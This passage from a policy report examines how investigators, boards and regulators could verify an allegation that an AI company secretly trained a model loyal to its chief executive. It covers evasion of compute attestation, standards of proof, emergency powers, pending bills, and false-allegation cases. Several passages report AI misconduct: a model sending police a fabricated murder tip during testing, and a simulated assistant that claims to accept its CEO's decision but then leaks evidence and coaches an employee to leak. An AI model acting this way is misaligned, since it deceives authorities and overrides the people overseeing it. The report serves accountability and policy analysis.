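### How a guilty company could still pass

Attestation covers only the program that the auditor asks about, and Gloria Z notes that the operator could start a second program on the same machine, isolated from the first. The company could also use chips that it hasn't declared. To stop companies from leaving whole clusters out of the inventory, Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras to monitor the chips, a registry that tracks each chip from the factory, and inspectors to count them.

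A signed record shows that the declared training code ran, but a few lines in a very long program could secretly add or change examples during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ways to test for code and data designed to fool a rerun among the unsolved problems, so for now somebody has to read the code.

False inputs can also pass these checks. A dataset full of flattery for the chief executive gets a valid hash, and a model trained on it gets a valid training record. The record needs to go back to the initial random weights, because one that starts with an existing model won't show what the company did to that model earlier. An attested system prompt can be neutral while a search tool or user profile supplies the real instructions.

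Finally, an executive could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as planning a cyberattack. The weights would match, and the chip-hours would be listed as ordinary use. Gloria Z suggests that attested software could send every request through a safety filter and a log. The chief executive in the invented case would then need a machine running different software to have an unlogged account. MIRI thinks that monitoring the cables could also reveal forbidden uses, but a person or program would have to examine what users wrote.

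The invented run is also smaller than the activity most of these proposals target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on thousands of chips running for several months. It describes six possible layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people. It predicts that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

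## How strong must the evidence be before someone intervenes?

In the invented case, an investigator who started with a 10% probability that the allegation was true reached 31% on the employee's testimony alone. That is more than enough to justify telling the company to keep its records, but far too little to convict anyone of a crime. For actions between these two, officials and directors can borrow legal standards of proof or compare the harm each possible mistake would do.

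### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a decision-maker must reach before acting. These are the main American ones, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that an officer can state, rather than a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Search warrants and arrests |
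| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability | Ending a parent's rights; many fraud claims |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt of guilt | Criminal convictions |

An agency can demand documents with less evidence than any of these requires, as *Morton Salt* established. If the agency later holds a formal hearing, it normally decides by a preponderance of the evidence. A court reviewing that decision usually asks only whether a reasonable person could have reached it.

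Only the preponderance standard has an obvious number, anything above 50%. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be turned into a percentage because it depends on all the circumstances. Judges also disagree about the numbers. When Judge Jack Weinstein surveyed the other judges in his district for *United States v. Fatico* (1978), their figures ranged from 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Some judges would not give a figure.

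Defining the standard of proof as a fixed probability would cause trouble even if everyone agreed on the number. A court that told jurors to convict at 90% certainty would be accepting one wrongful conviction in ten in the closest cases. Courts are also reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. If a survey found that 60% of AI companies had secretly trained a model, a judge would be very unlikely to hold a particular company liable on that figure, because it is not evidence of what that company did.

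### A threshold based on costs

A regulator choosing between a letter and a shutdown can't avoid numbers so easily. Let *p* be the probability that the misconduct is real, *A* the cost of acting when the company is innocent, and *B* the cost of holding back when it is guilty. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pB*. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*. Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *B*), so the rule is:

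**act when p > A / (A + B)**

The threshold for intervening depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose *B*, the harm from failing to act on a true allegation, is 100. A preservation demand that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent company is justified if the probability that the allegation is true is above 1/101, or about 1%. A pause in training that does 50 units of harm is justified above 50/150, or about 33%.

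Legal standards of proof fit this pattern. In an ordinary lawsuit, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving the claimant with nothing, so the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

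The rule assumes that the step would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only a share *e*, the threshold rises to *A* / (*A* + *eB*). For a pause that would prevent half the harm, the threshold would be 50% instead of 33%.

### When to wait

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but an investigator can usually wait for more evidence. Suppose the probability has reached 50%. Pausing at once has an expected loss of 25, since there is a 50% chance of wasting 50.

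The regulator could instead send auditors for two weeks. With the full access assumed earlier, they would confirm a true allegation 80% of the time and never confirm a false one. This calculation ignores the cost of the audit itself. If the company is innocent, waiting does no harm. If it is guilty and does 10 of the 100 units of harm during the audit, the expected harm is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28. The company is 50% likely to be guilty, so the expected harm from waiting is 14, which makes waiting the better choice.

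If 50 units of harm would occur in the first two weeks, waiting would lead to a loss of 30 units, so the regulator should pause training immediately. Waiting and pausing are equally good if the harm in those two weeks would be 37.5 units, and pausing is better above that.

A poor audit is not worth waiting for. If the company chose the records and the audit would confirm a true allegation only 10% of the time, an audit that found nothing would lower the probability that the allegation is true only from 50% to 47%. The regulator would still have grounds for a pause but would have lost two weeks.

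### When the costs are in dispute

Nobody has measured *A* or *B* for a frontier AI company, and the people who would estimate them have opposite interests. The company bears the loss from a mistaken pause, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed abuse. If the loss from a mistaken pause stays at 50, someone who puts the harm from holding back at 20 needs a probability of 71% before pausing, and someone who puts it at 1,000 needs less than 5%, so the two could agree on every fact in the case and still reach opposite decisions.

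Catastrophic harms make this worse. When *B* is 10,000, the threshold for a pause is about 0.5%. Almost any detailed accusation would reach that, so anyone who described a large enough disaster could stop a company's work.

Misconduct doesn't always end in disaster. If a secret loyalty has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 10,000, then *B* is 100 again. But that 1% is also a guess. A pause could do enormous harm too, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

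The rule is most useful for identifying decisions that are justified despite the disagreement over *B*. At 31%, a preservation demand is justified whether *B* is 20 or 10,000. The pause is justified if *B* is 1,000 but not if it is 20 or 100, so an official who orders one at 31% is relying mostly on an estimate of the harm.

### A ladder for the invented case

The table gives each step an illustrative cost and keeps *B* at 100. The last column applies the earlier likelihood ratios to the sceptical investigator, whose starting probability was 1%. Each document has a likelihood ratio of 5 and must be evidence of the favouritism itself.

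| Step | Cost if the company is innocent | Threshold | Evidence that would get the sceptic there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | 1 | 1% | The employee's testimony (4%) |
| Demand documents | 5 | 5% | Testimony plus a confirmed detail with a ratio of 2 (7%) |
| Send auditors | 15 | 13% | Testimony plus one document (17%) |
| Restrict one model | 30 | 23% | Testimony plus two independent documents (50%) |
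| Pause training | 50 | 33% | The same (50%) |
| Remove leaders | 200 | 67% | Testimony plus three independent documents (83%) |

By the same arithmetic, the investigator whose estimate is 31% could already restrict the model. Sending auditors first would usually be better, because they might settle the question within weeks. Milder steps also produce the evidence needed for stronger ones, and a preservation demand gives the company less chance to destroy that evidence.

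A narrow restriction can do much less harm than the table indicates. Closing the unlogged account, or requiring the company to log it, would inconvenience only a few people. If we score that harm as 2, the threshold is about 2%.

A general pause in training is a poor response to this allegation because the ten-day run is already over, and stopping other runs would do little about it. If a pause prevented only a tenth of the harm, the allegation would need to be at least 83% likely to be true to justify one. A pause would make more sense if investigators found that the altered model was helping to build its successors.

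Directors also need evidence of the chief executive's own role before removing him. He may not have ordered the run, since an engineer hoping to please him could have done it alone.

### Emergency powers in other industries

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks have long been able to act before a full hearing. Their powers differ most in how quickly someone else reviews the decision.

| US power | Trigger | How long it lasts | Review |
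|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate | The FAA judges that there is a safety emergency | Until the FAA lifts it or the appeal ends | The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency; a separate board rules within 5 days, and on the whole case within 60 |
| The health secretary suspends approval of a medicine | An imminent hazard to public health | Until proceedings to withdraw the medicine end | An expedited hearing, with no fixed deadline |
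| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halts a drug trial | For example, an unreasonable and significant risk to participants | Until the FDA is satisfied | The FDA explains its reasons within 30 days and answers the company's full response within another 30 |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspends trading in a share | The public interest and the protection of investors | Up to 10 business days | The company can petition the SEC |
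| A bank regulator suspends an executive | Formal charges, and a need to protect the bank or its depositors | Until the case ends | The executive has 10 days to ask a federal court for a stay |

The FAA can also ground a whole type of aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm that waiting can do. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, with new instructions to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents,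 and kept it grounded for 20 months.

The health secretary's power is at the other extreme. A secretary has used it once, in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause fatal acid build-up in the blood. Even then, the order gave patients and doctors 90 days to change treatments.

Short time limits work only if officials can't keep renewing them. In the 1970s the SEC halted trading in Canadian Javelin shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day suspension after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the law did not allow a series of suspensions based on the same circumstances.

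### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a blocking power with limits on the states.

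The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, has since revised the bill, so some of these details may have changed.

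The process has two stages:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary could issue one on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment, and without warning the company if the danger left no time. It would last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide.
- **Final order.** This would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. A federal court could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

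At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules for suspending a contractor, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If courts read the bill that way, the Secretary could suspend a model even if the probability that the facts behind the order were true was well below 50%. The Secretary would also have to show only a "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe, not that one was likely.

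The review process is the weakest part. A company that requested a hearing on the tenth day might wait until the fortieth for an answer from the same department that issued the order. A court could consider the order before then only if the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. By contrast, an airline can get a ruling from a separate board in about a week.

Other parts of the July bill are more careful. The Secretary could limit an order to particular people or uses, which would suit the unlogged account. An order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a company could not avoid the order with a short training run. As in *Sloan*, the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

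Even so, the power might not apply to the invented case, because a chatbot that praises its maker's chief executive doesn't threaten 50 lives. The employee would need evidence that the private users were planning something like a cyberattack. The bill's definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight or gives help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

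The other proposals use different triggers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). "Could cause" is a much lower bar than "imminent", because almost any frontier model might meet it.

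Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would largely avoid the question of how much suspicion is enough by requiring a company to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement applies to release, so it would help with the public chatbot but perhaps not with a model the chief executive never intends to release.

### Amodei's proposal

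Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also prefers rules that apply even when no one has made an accusation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

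The speed limit would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. A fixed wait requires no evidence against any company, so a regulator can't apply it selectively. But it delays every company, guilty or not, so it is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than *A*.

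The evaluators matter more for an insider's allegation because someone who already has an employee's access could check a chip reservation without first persuading a judge or a regulator. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If auditors are already there, asking them to examine one more job costs less than sending in a new team, so weaker evidence would be enough to justify the check.

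Amodei runs the company that many of these rules would govern, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were received coldly outside it. But he has not asked for legal protection in return. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

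### Acting early and limiting discretion

Most of what current law offers, including lawsuits, comes after the harm. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law has no emergency mechanism. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would not have to reduce it. This gap and the speed of the technology are the best arguments for acting early, since a model can attack a network or help train its successor long before a court hears the case.

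The argument for early action is much stronger for mild interventions than for severe ones. An unnecessary demand to preserve evidence costs a company some storage and legal fees, while an unnecessary suspension could permanently drive away customers. An official might also use a vague power to punish a company for its politics. If courts treat a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing system could face the rules that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to decide promptly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof.

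Officials still have discretion if lawmakers refuse to create an emergency power, because they can improvise with other laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have limited this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

That would also concentrate the power in one cabinet secretary, who could threaten an AI company with an order to get a favour, such as a model that produces favourable answers about the president. The bill would require notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders, but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a suspension for up to 45 days.

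## What harm can a believable but false allegation do?

An official who acts on allegations that are 31% likely to be true will be wrong more than twice as often as right. Two cases from outside the AI industry show the harm such mistakes can do, one at the carmaker Renault and the other in American intelligence before the Iraq war.

### Renault's imaginary spies

In January 2011 Renault dismissed three executives, Michel Balthazard, Matthieu Tenenbaum and Bertrand Rochette, for allegedly selling secrets about its electric cars. The affair began the previous August with an anonymous letter. Renault then paid an unnamed informant, who supposedly supplied details of the men's secret bank accounts in Switzerland and Liechtenstein.

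The story was easy to believe. Renault was investing heavily in electric cars and expected competitors to want its plans. Dominique Gevrey, the security manager who dealt with the informant, was a former military intelligence agent. The account details also made the story seem credible because a liar would seem likely to avoid details that can be checked, although such details are good evidence only after someone has checked them.

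Rochette told just-auto that when Renault's security staff asked him about a Swiss account, he offered to go to Switzerland and look. He said they took him there, left him waiting all morning and then told him the mission was cancelled.

Renault (2011) later published a list of its other failures. Managers ignored the company's rules for ethics complaints until they had suspended the men, and never referred the case to the internal auditors. Those responsible for the suspensions did not critically review the security department's very short notes. Somebody also falsely told the board in writing that the complaint was going through the normal procedure.

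The error emerged because Renault filed a criminal complaint, which brought in French counter-intelligence. Its agents found that the account numbers did not exist, according to *Renault 'espionage' could be just a bad case of office politics* (Lichfield, 2011). The Independent's *Renault security chief arrested over 'fake spy scandal' allegations* adds that Gevrey had made the agents suspicious by refusing to name his source. Police arrested him as he was about to board a flight to Guinea, and he came under formal investigation for conspiracy to defraud. According to Gasgoo, his lawyer said he was innocent and that money in a Swiss account was meant to pay the informant.

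Renault apologised in March and agreed to compensate the three men, but only Tenenbaum returned, according to Auto123. The chief operating officer gave up his post, and several other managers lost theirs. The damage also spread beyond the company. The Irish Times' *Renault apologises to fired executives as espionage prosecutions collapse* reports that anonymous government sources had hinted at Chinese involvement, which Beijing sharply denied, and that France's industry minister had spoken of "economic warfare".

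### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi who asked for asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American officials gave him the code name Curveball. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

*Case Study* (2005), by the presidential commission that investigated the failure, explains why CIA analysts believed him. His descriptions were detailed and technical, and American contractors who replicated his design found that it worked. Satellite images confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed. Iraq had also hidden a real biological weapons programme before 1991.

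None of this was strong evidence. An engineer can describe a workable factory that nobody has built. At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer who distrusted him pointed out that knowing a site proved only that he had been there.

The official estimate cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but all but one had provided only a single report. American intelligence had already labelled one of these single-report sources a fabricator, and another withdrew his claim after the invasion.

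Analysts also explained away contrary evidence. When images showed a wall across the route the mobile laboratories supposedly took, they suggested that Iraq might have put it up temporarily to deceive satellites. An investigator would make the same mistake by treating both suspicious and ordinary training logs as signs of a secret loyalty.

The Defense Intelligence Agency never tried to vet Curveball because the officials handling his reports considered themselves a mere "conduit". Germany refused to let the CIA question him. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), only one American official had met him before the war, and that official came away with doubts. Several CIA officers also had doubts, but the commission found no evidence that the agency's leaders passed those doubts on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who relied on Curveball's claims in his speech to the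 United Nations on 5 February 2003.

The invasion began about six weeks later. The United States had other reasons to invade and might have done so anyway, so nobody can say how many of the deaths resulted from his lie. But the claim about mobile laboratories was among the most alarming in the case for war.

Ordinary employment checks exposed him afterwards. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records confirmed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. In 2011 he admitted he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein, according to RFE/RL.

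German intelligence had missed an earlier chance to stop Curveball. DefenceTalk reports that he said he backed down when the agency confronted him with his former boss's denial, but that it kept taking him seriously. An investigator in the invented case should start with similar checks, such as whether the employee worked at the company in March and had access to the systems they describe.

### Lies and other errors

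Curveball lied, but false allegations can also come from honest people. There are four main kinds of error.

There is no well-documented case of an AI company employee inventing an allegation of this kind. The anonymous post about Llama 4 is unproven but not necessarily false. Forged documents are often easy to expose if someone examines them. Before the Iraq war, the CIA waited months to examine forged papers about a supposed uranium sale from Niger to Iraq. One of the papers mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

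A false allegation can be an honest mistake. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first count of Claude's attacks on real systems missed one from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An employee who had read only the first review could have sworn in good faith that there were three attacks, when there were at least four.

People can misread technical evidence. Most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. A smaller example comes from Lamerton and Roger's experiment, where about a third of a model's apparent confessions did not match its real loyalty. An employee who saw one of those replies might sincerely report a loyalty the model did not have.

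**An allegation can rest on true facts but explain them wrongly.** Grok 4 did search for Elon Musk's opinions, but the hidden instruction that people suspected probably did not exist. In the invented case, the company might have trained a model to favour the chief executive so that its safety team could test ways of detecting secret loyalties. The chip reservation, the training data and the employee's testimony would all be genuine. Authenticating the documents would make the false conclusion more convincing, so investigators also need to find out who asked for the model and what they did with it.

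### Allegations made by AI

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms.

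One of the pages had a police tip form. The model filled it in as a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page did not describe the killer, so a detective who checked the tip against the page would have had reason to doubt it.

Nobody investigated the tip, because the police system had flagged it as spam. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The company had taken 72 days to notice the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the delay.

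Someone had given the model an open-ended task, and a request for witnesses on a form was enough to lead it to mislead the police, even without a motive. AI can also produce misleading reports in large numbers. Suppose a regulator receives 50 allegations a year and 10 are true. If AI agents add 950 false ones, the share that is true falls from 20% to 1%.

Asking for inside knowledge would not solve this problem, because an AI agent working inside the company may know its code names, computing clusters and job numbers. The agent could give a convincing account of a secret training run even if no human had seen one. Investigators need to speak to a real person and ask whether AI found the evidence, selected it or wrote the complaint.

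An AI system might also work through a human whistleblower. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant called Atlas on a fictional version of the company's safety team. Atlas found evidence that a new model had failed a safety test and emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on leaking it.

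Researchers built the scenario to see what the model would do under these conditions, so the result does not show how often this would happen in a real company. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, told the Bureau that such scenarios can be set up to produce a particular outcome. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, was more worried about who would be accountable, since nobody had told the model to leak anything and much of Jenny's motivation came from the model.

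A journalist who heard from both Jenny and Atlas might think they had two sources, although Jenny was mostly repeating what Atlas had told her. Jenny could be sincere even if the evidence was incomplete. A model can also make biased accusations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that Anthropic, in its review of the Claude attacks, identified "biased reasoning", in which models interpret evidence selectively to justify their own actions.

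### If the chief executive is innocent

If a regulator or board acts on the hypothetical allegation and it turns out to be false, the most obvious victim is the chief executive, who could lose his job. The engineers who ran the 2,000-chip job could also lose their positions, and might have more trouble finding new ones. A later apology may not repair a career. Two of the Renault executives, for example, refused to go back.

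If the company is publicly traded, a believable false allegation could lower its share price within minutes. A 5% fall at a company worth $1 trillion would reduce its market value by $50 billion. The price may recover, but people who sold at the bottom would not get their money back. Someone who had bet on the fall would profit, which gives investigators another motive to look for.

An investigation can also expose secrets. If officials copy the weights onto a poorly protected computer and someone steals them, the company will not get them back even if investigators clear its chief executive. Rivals could learn about training methods from documents filed in court or hire away the staff during a pause.

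The company may also have to stop work that makes its models safer. After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The precaution was sensible, but it also prevented any safety tests that needed that access. An order to shut down every model trained to be secretly loyal could end the research meant to detect such models.

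A government could use a false allegation as a pretext to seize the model. An official could claim that the model was secretly loyal to someone and too dangerous to leave with the company, then demand custody of the weights. If the official went on to use the model for political purposes, the intervention would have caused the kind of abuse it was supposed to prevent. An allegation of secret loyalty works well as a pretext because the company would find it very hard to prove that its model has no hidden loyalty.

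Finally, a false alarm makes the next true one less convincing. In the invented case, testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability from 10% to 31%. If investigators conclude from a famous hoax that detailed false stories are twice as common as they had thought, the ratio falls to 2 and the same testimony raises it only to 18%. The investigators may be right to adjust, but honest employees will then need more evidence to get help.

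### Which safeguards would have worked?

| Safeguard | At Renault | Before the Iraq war | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate review team | The internal auditors never received the case | CIA officers questioned Curveball, but the analysts who believed him prevailed | Reviewers may see only a summary |
| Chance to reply | Checking the bank accounts could have cleared the men | Analysts dismissed Iraq's true explanation of the tubes as a cover story | Someone has to check the reply |
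| Confidential early stages | Silence would have spared the men public disgrace | Secrecy about Curveball made it harder to vet him | Secrecy can also hide a bad investigation |
| Reversible measures | Suspension on full pay would have done less harm than dismissal | Nobody could undo the invasion | Even a temporary measure can ruin a reputation |
| Published corrections | Renault apologised and published its failures | The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports more than a year after the invasion | A correction comes after the harm |

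A separate team should look for innocent explanations. It needs the original evidence and the authority to stop the case, and it should know the source's identity, even if nobody else does. Prados notes that the CIA's weapons analysts had already used Curveball's claims in an official estimate, so they had a stake in his being right. For the same reason, the people who found the employee in the invented case should not make the final decision.

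Giving an accused chief executive a chance to reply, which OpenAI's directors did not do for Sam Altman in 2023, is useful only if the questions are specific. Investigators should ask "Did you order this job?" rather than "Are you trustworthy?" They should then test the executive's answer as carefully as they tested the accusation. If the executive says the job was a safety experiment, they can ask the safety team for its results.

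A company should keep the accusation from the public but not from people who could check it. Renault instead hid its investigation from its board and the authorities, then told the public there was no doubt. In the invented case, a small group of directors, investigators and technical advisers could examine the claim before anyone told employees or investors. If the company has public shareholders, its lawyers would also need to decide when it had to disclose the investigation, and to stop insiders from trading in the meantime.

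Investigators could take reversible measures, such as closing the unlogged account, locking the disputed model without deleting it, and taking decisions about the inquiry away from the chief executive. They should inspect the weights on the company's premises, since a theft could not be reversed.

Corrections have to reach everyone who received the original claim. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another source on the mobile laboratories was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report. Analysts were using the report again by July, and it was later included in Powell's speech. A regulator that shares an allegation with other agencies should keep a list of recipients, tell them if the claim proves false and mark the original file as false. If it made the accusation in public, it should publish the correction just as prominently.

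### Time to destroy evidence

These safeguards take time, which a guilty chief executive could use to delete logs, warn colleagues and agree on a story. Suppose the allegation is 31% likely to be true, and an early warning would let a guilty company destroy the decisive records half the time. The warning would then ruin about 16% of investigations. But in the other 69% of cases the chief executive is innocent, and he may be unable to clear himself if he never gets to reply.

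Investigators can avoid most of this conflict by securing the evidence before they ask for a reply. A board committee could have its technical advisers copy the scheduler logs and lock the saved models one morning, interview the engineers that afternoon, and question the chief executive the next day. He would still have time to answer before the board decided whether to remove him. A regulator could first ask the cloud provider for its records or, with evidence of a crime, seek a search warrant.

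The objection is stronger when the only records are on machines the chief executive controls and nobody can copy them without his knowledge. A demand to preserve the records would warn him, and he might destroy them even though that could be a crime. Investigators may then have to restrict his access before hearing from him. The restriction should be short and easy to lift, and he should get a hearing within days, because there is still a good chance he has done nothing wrong.
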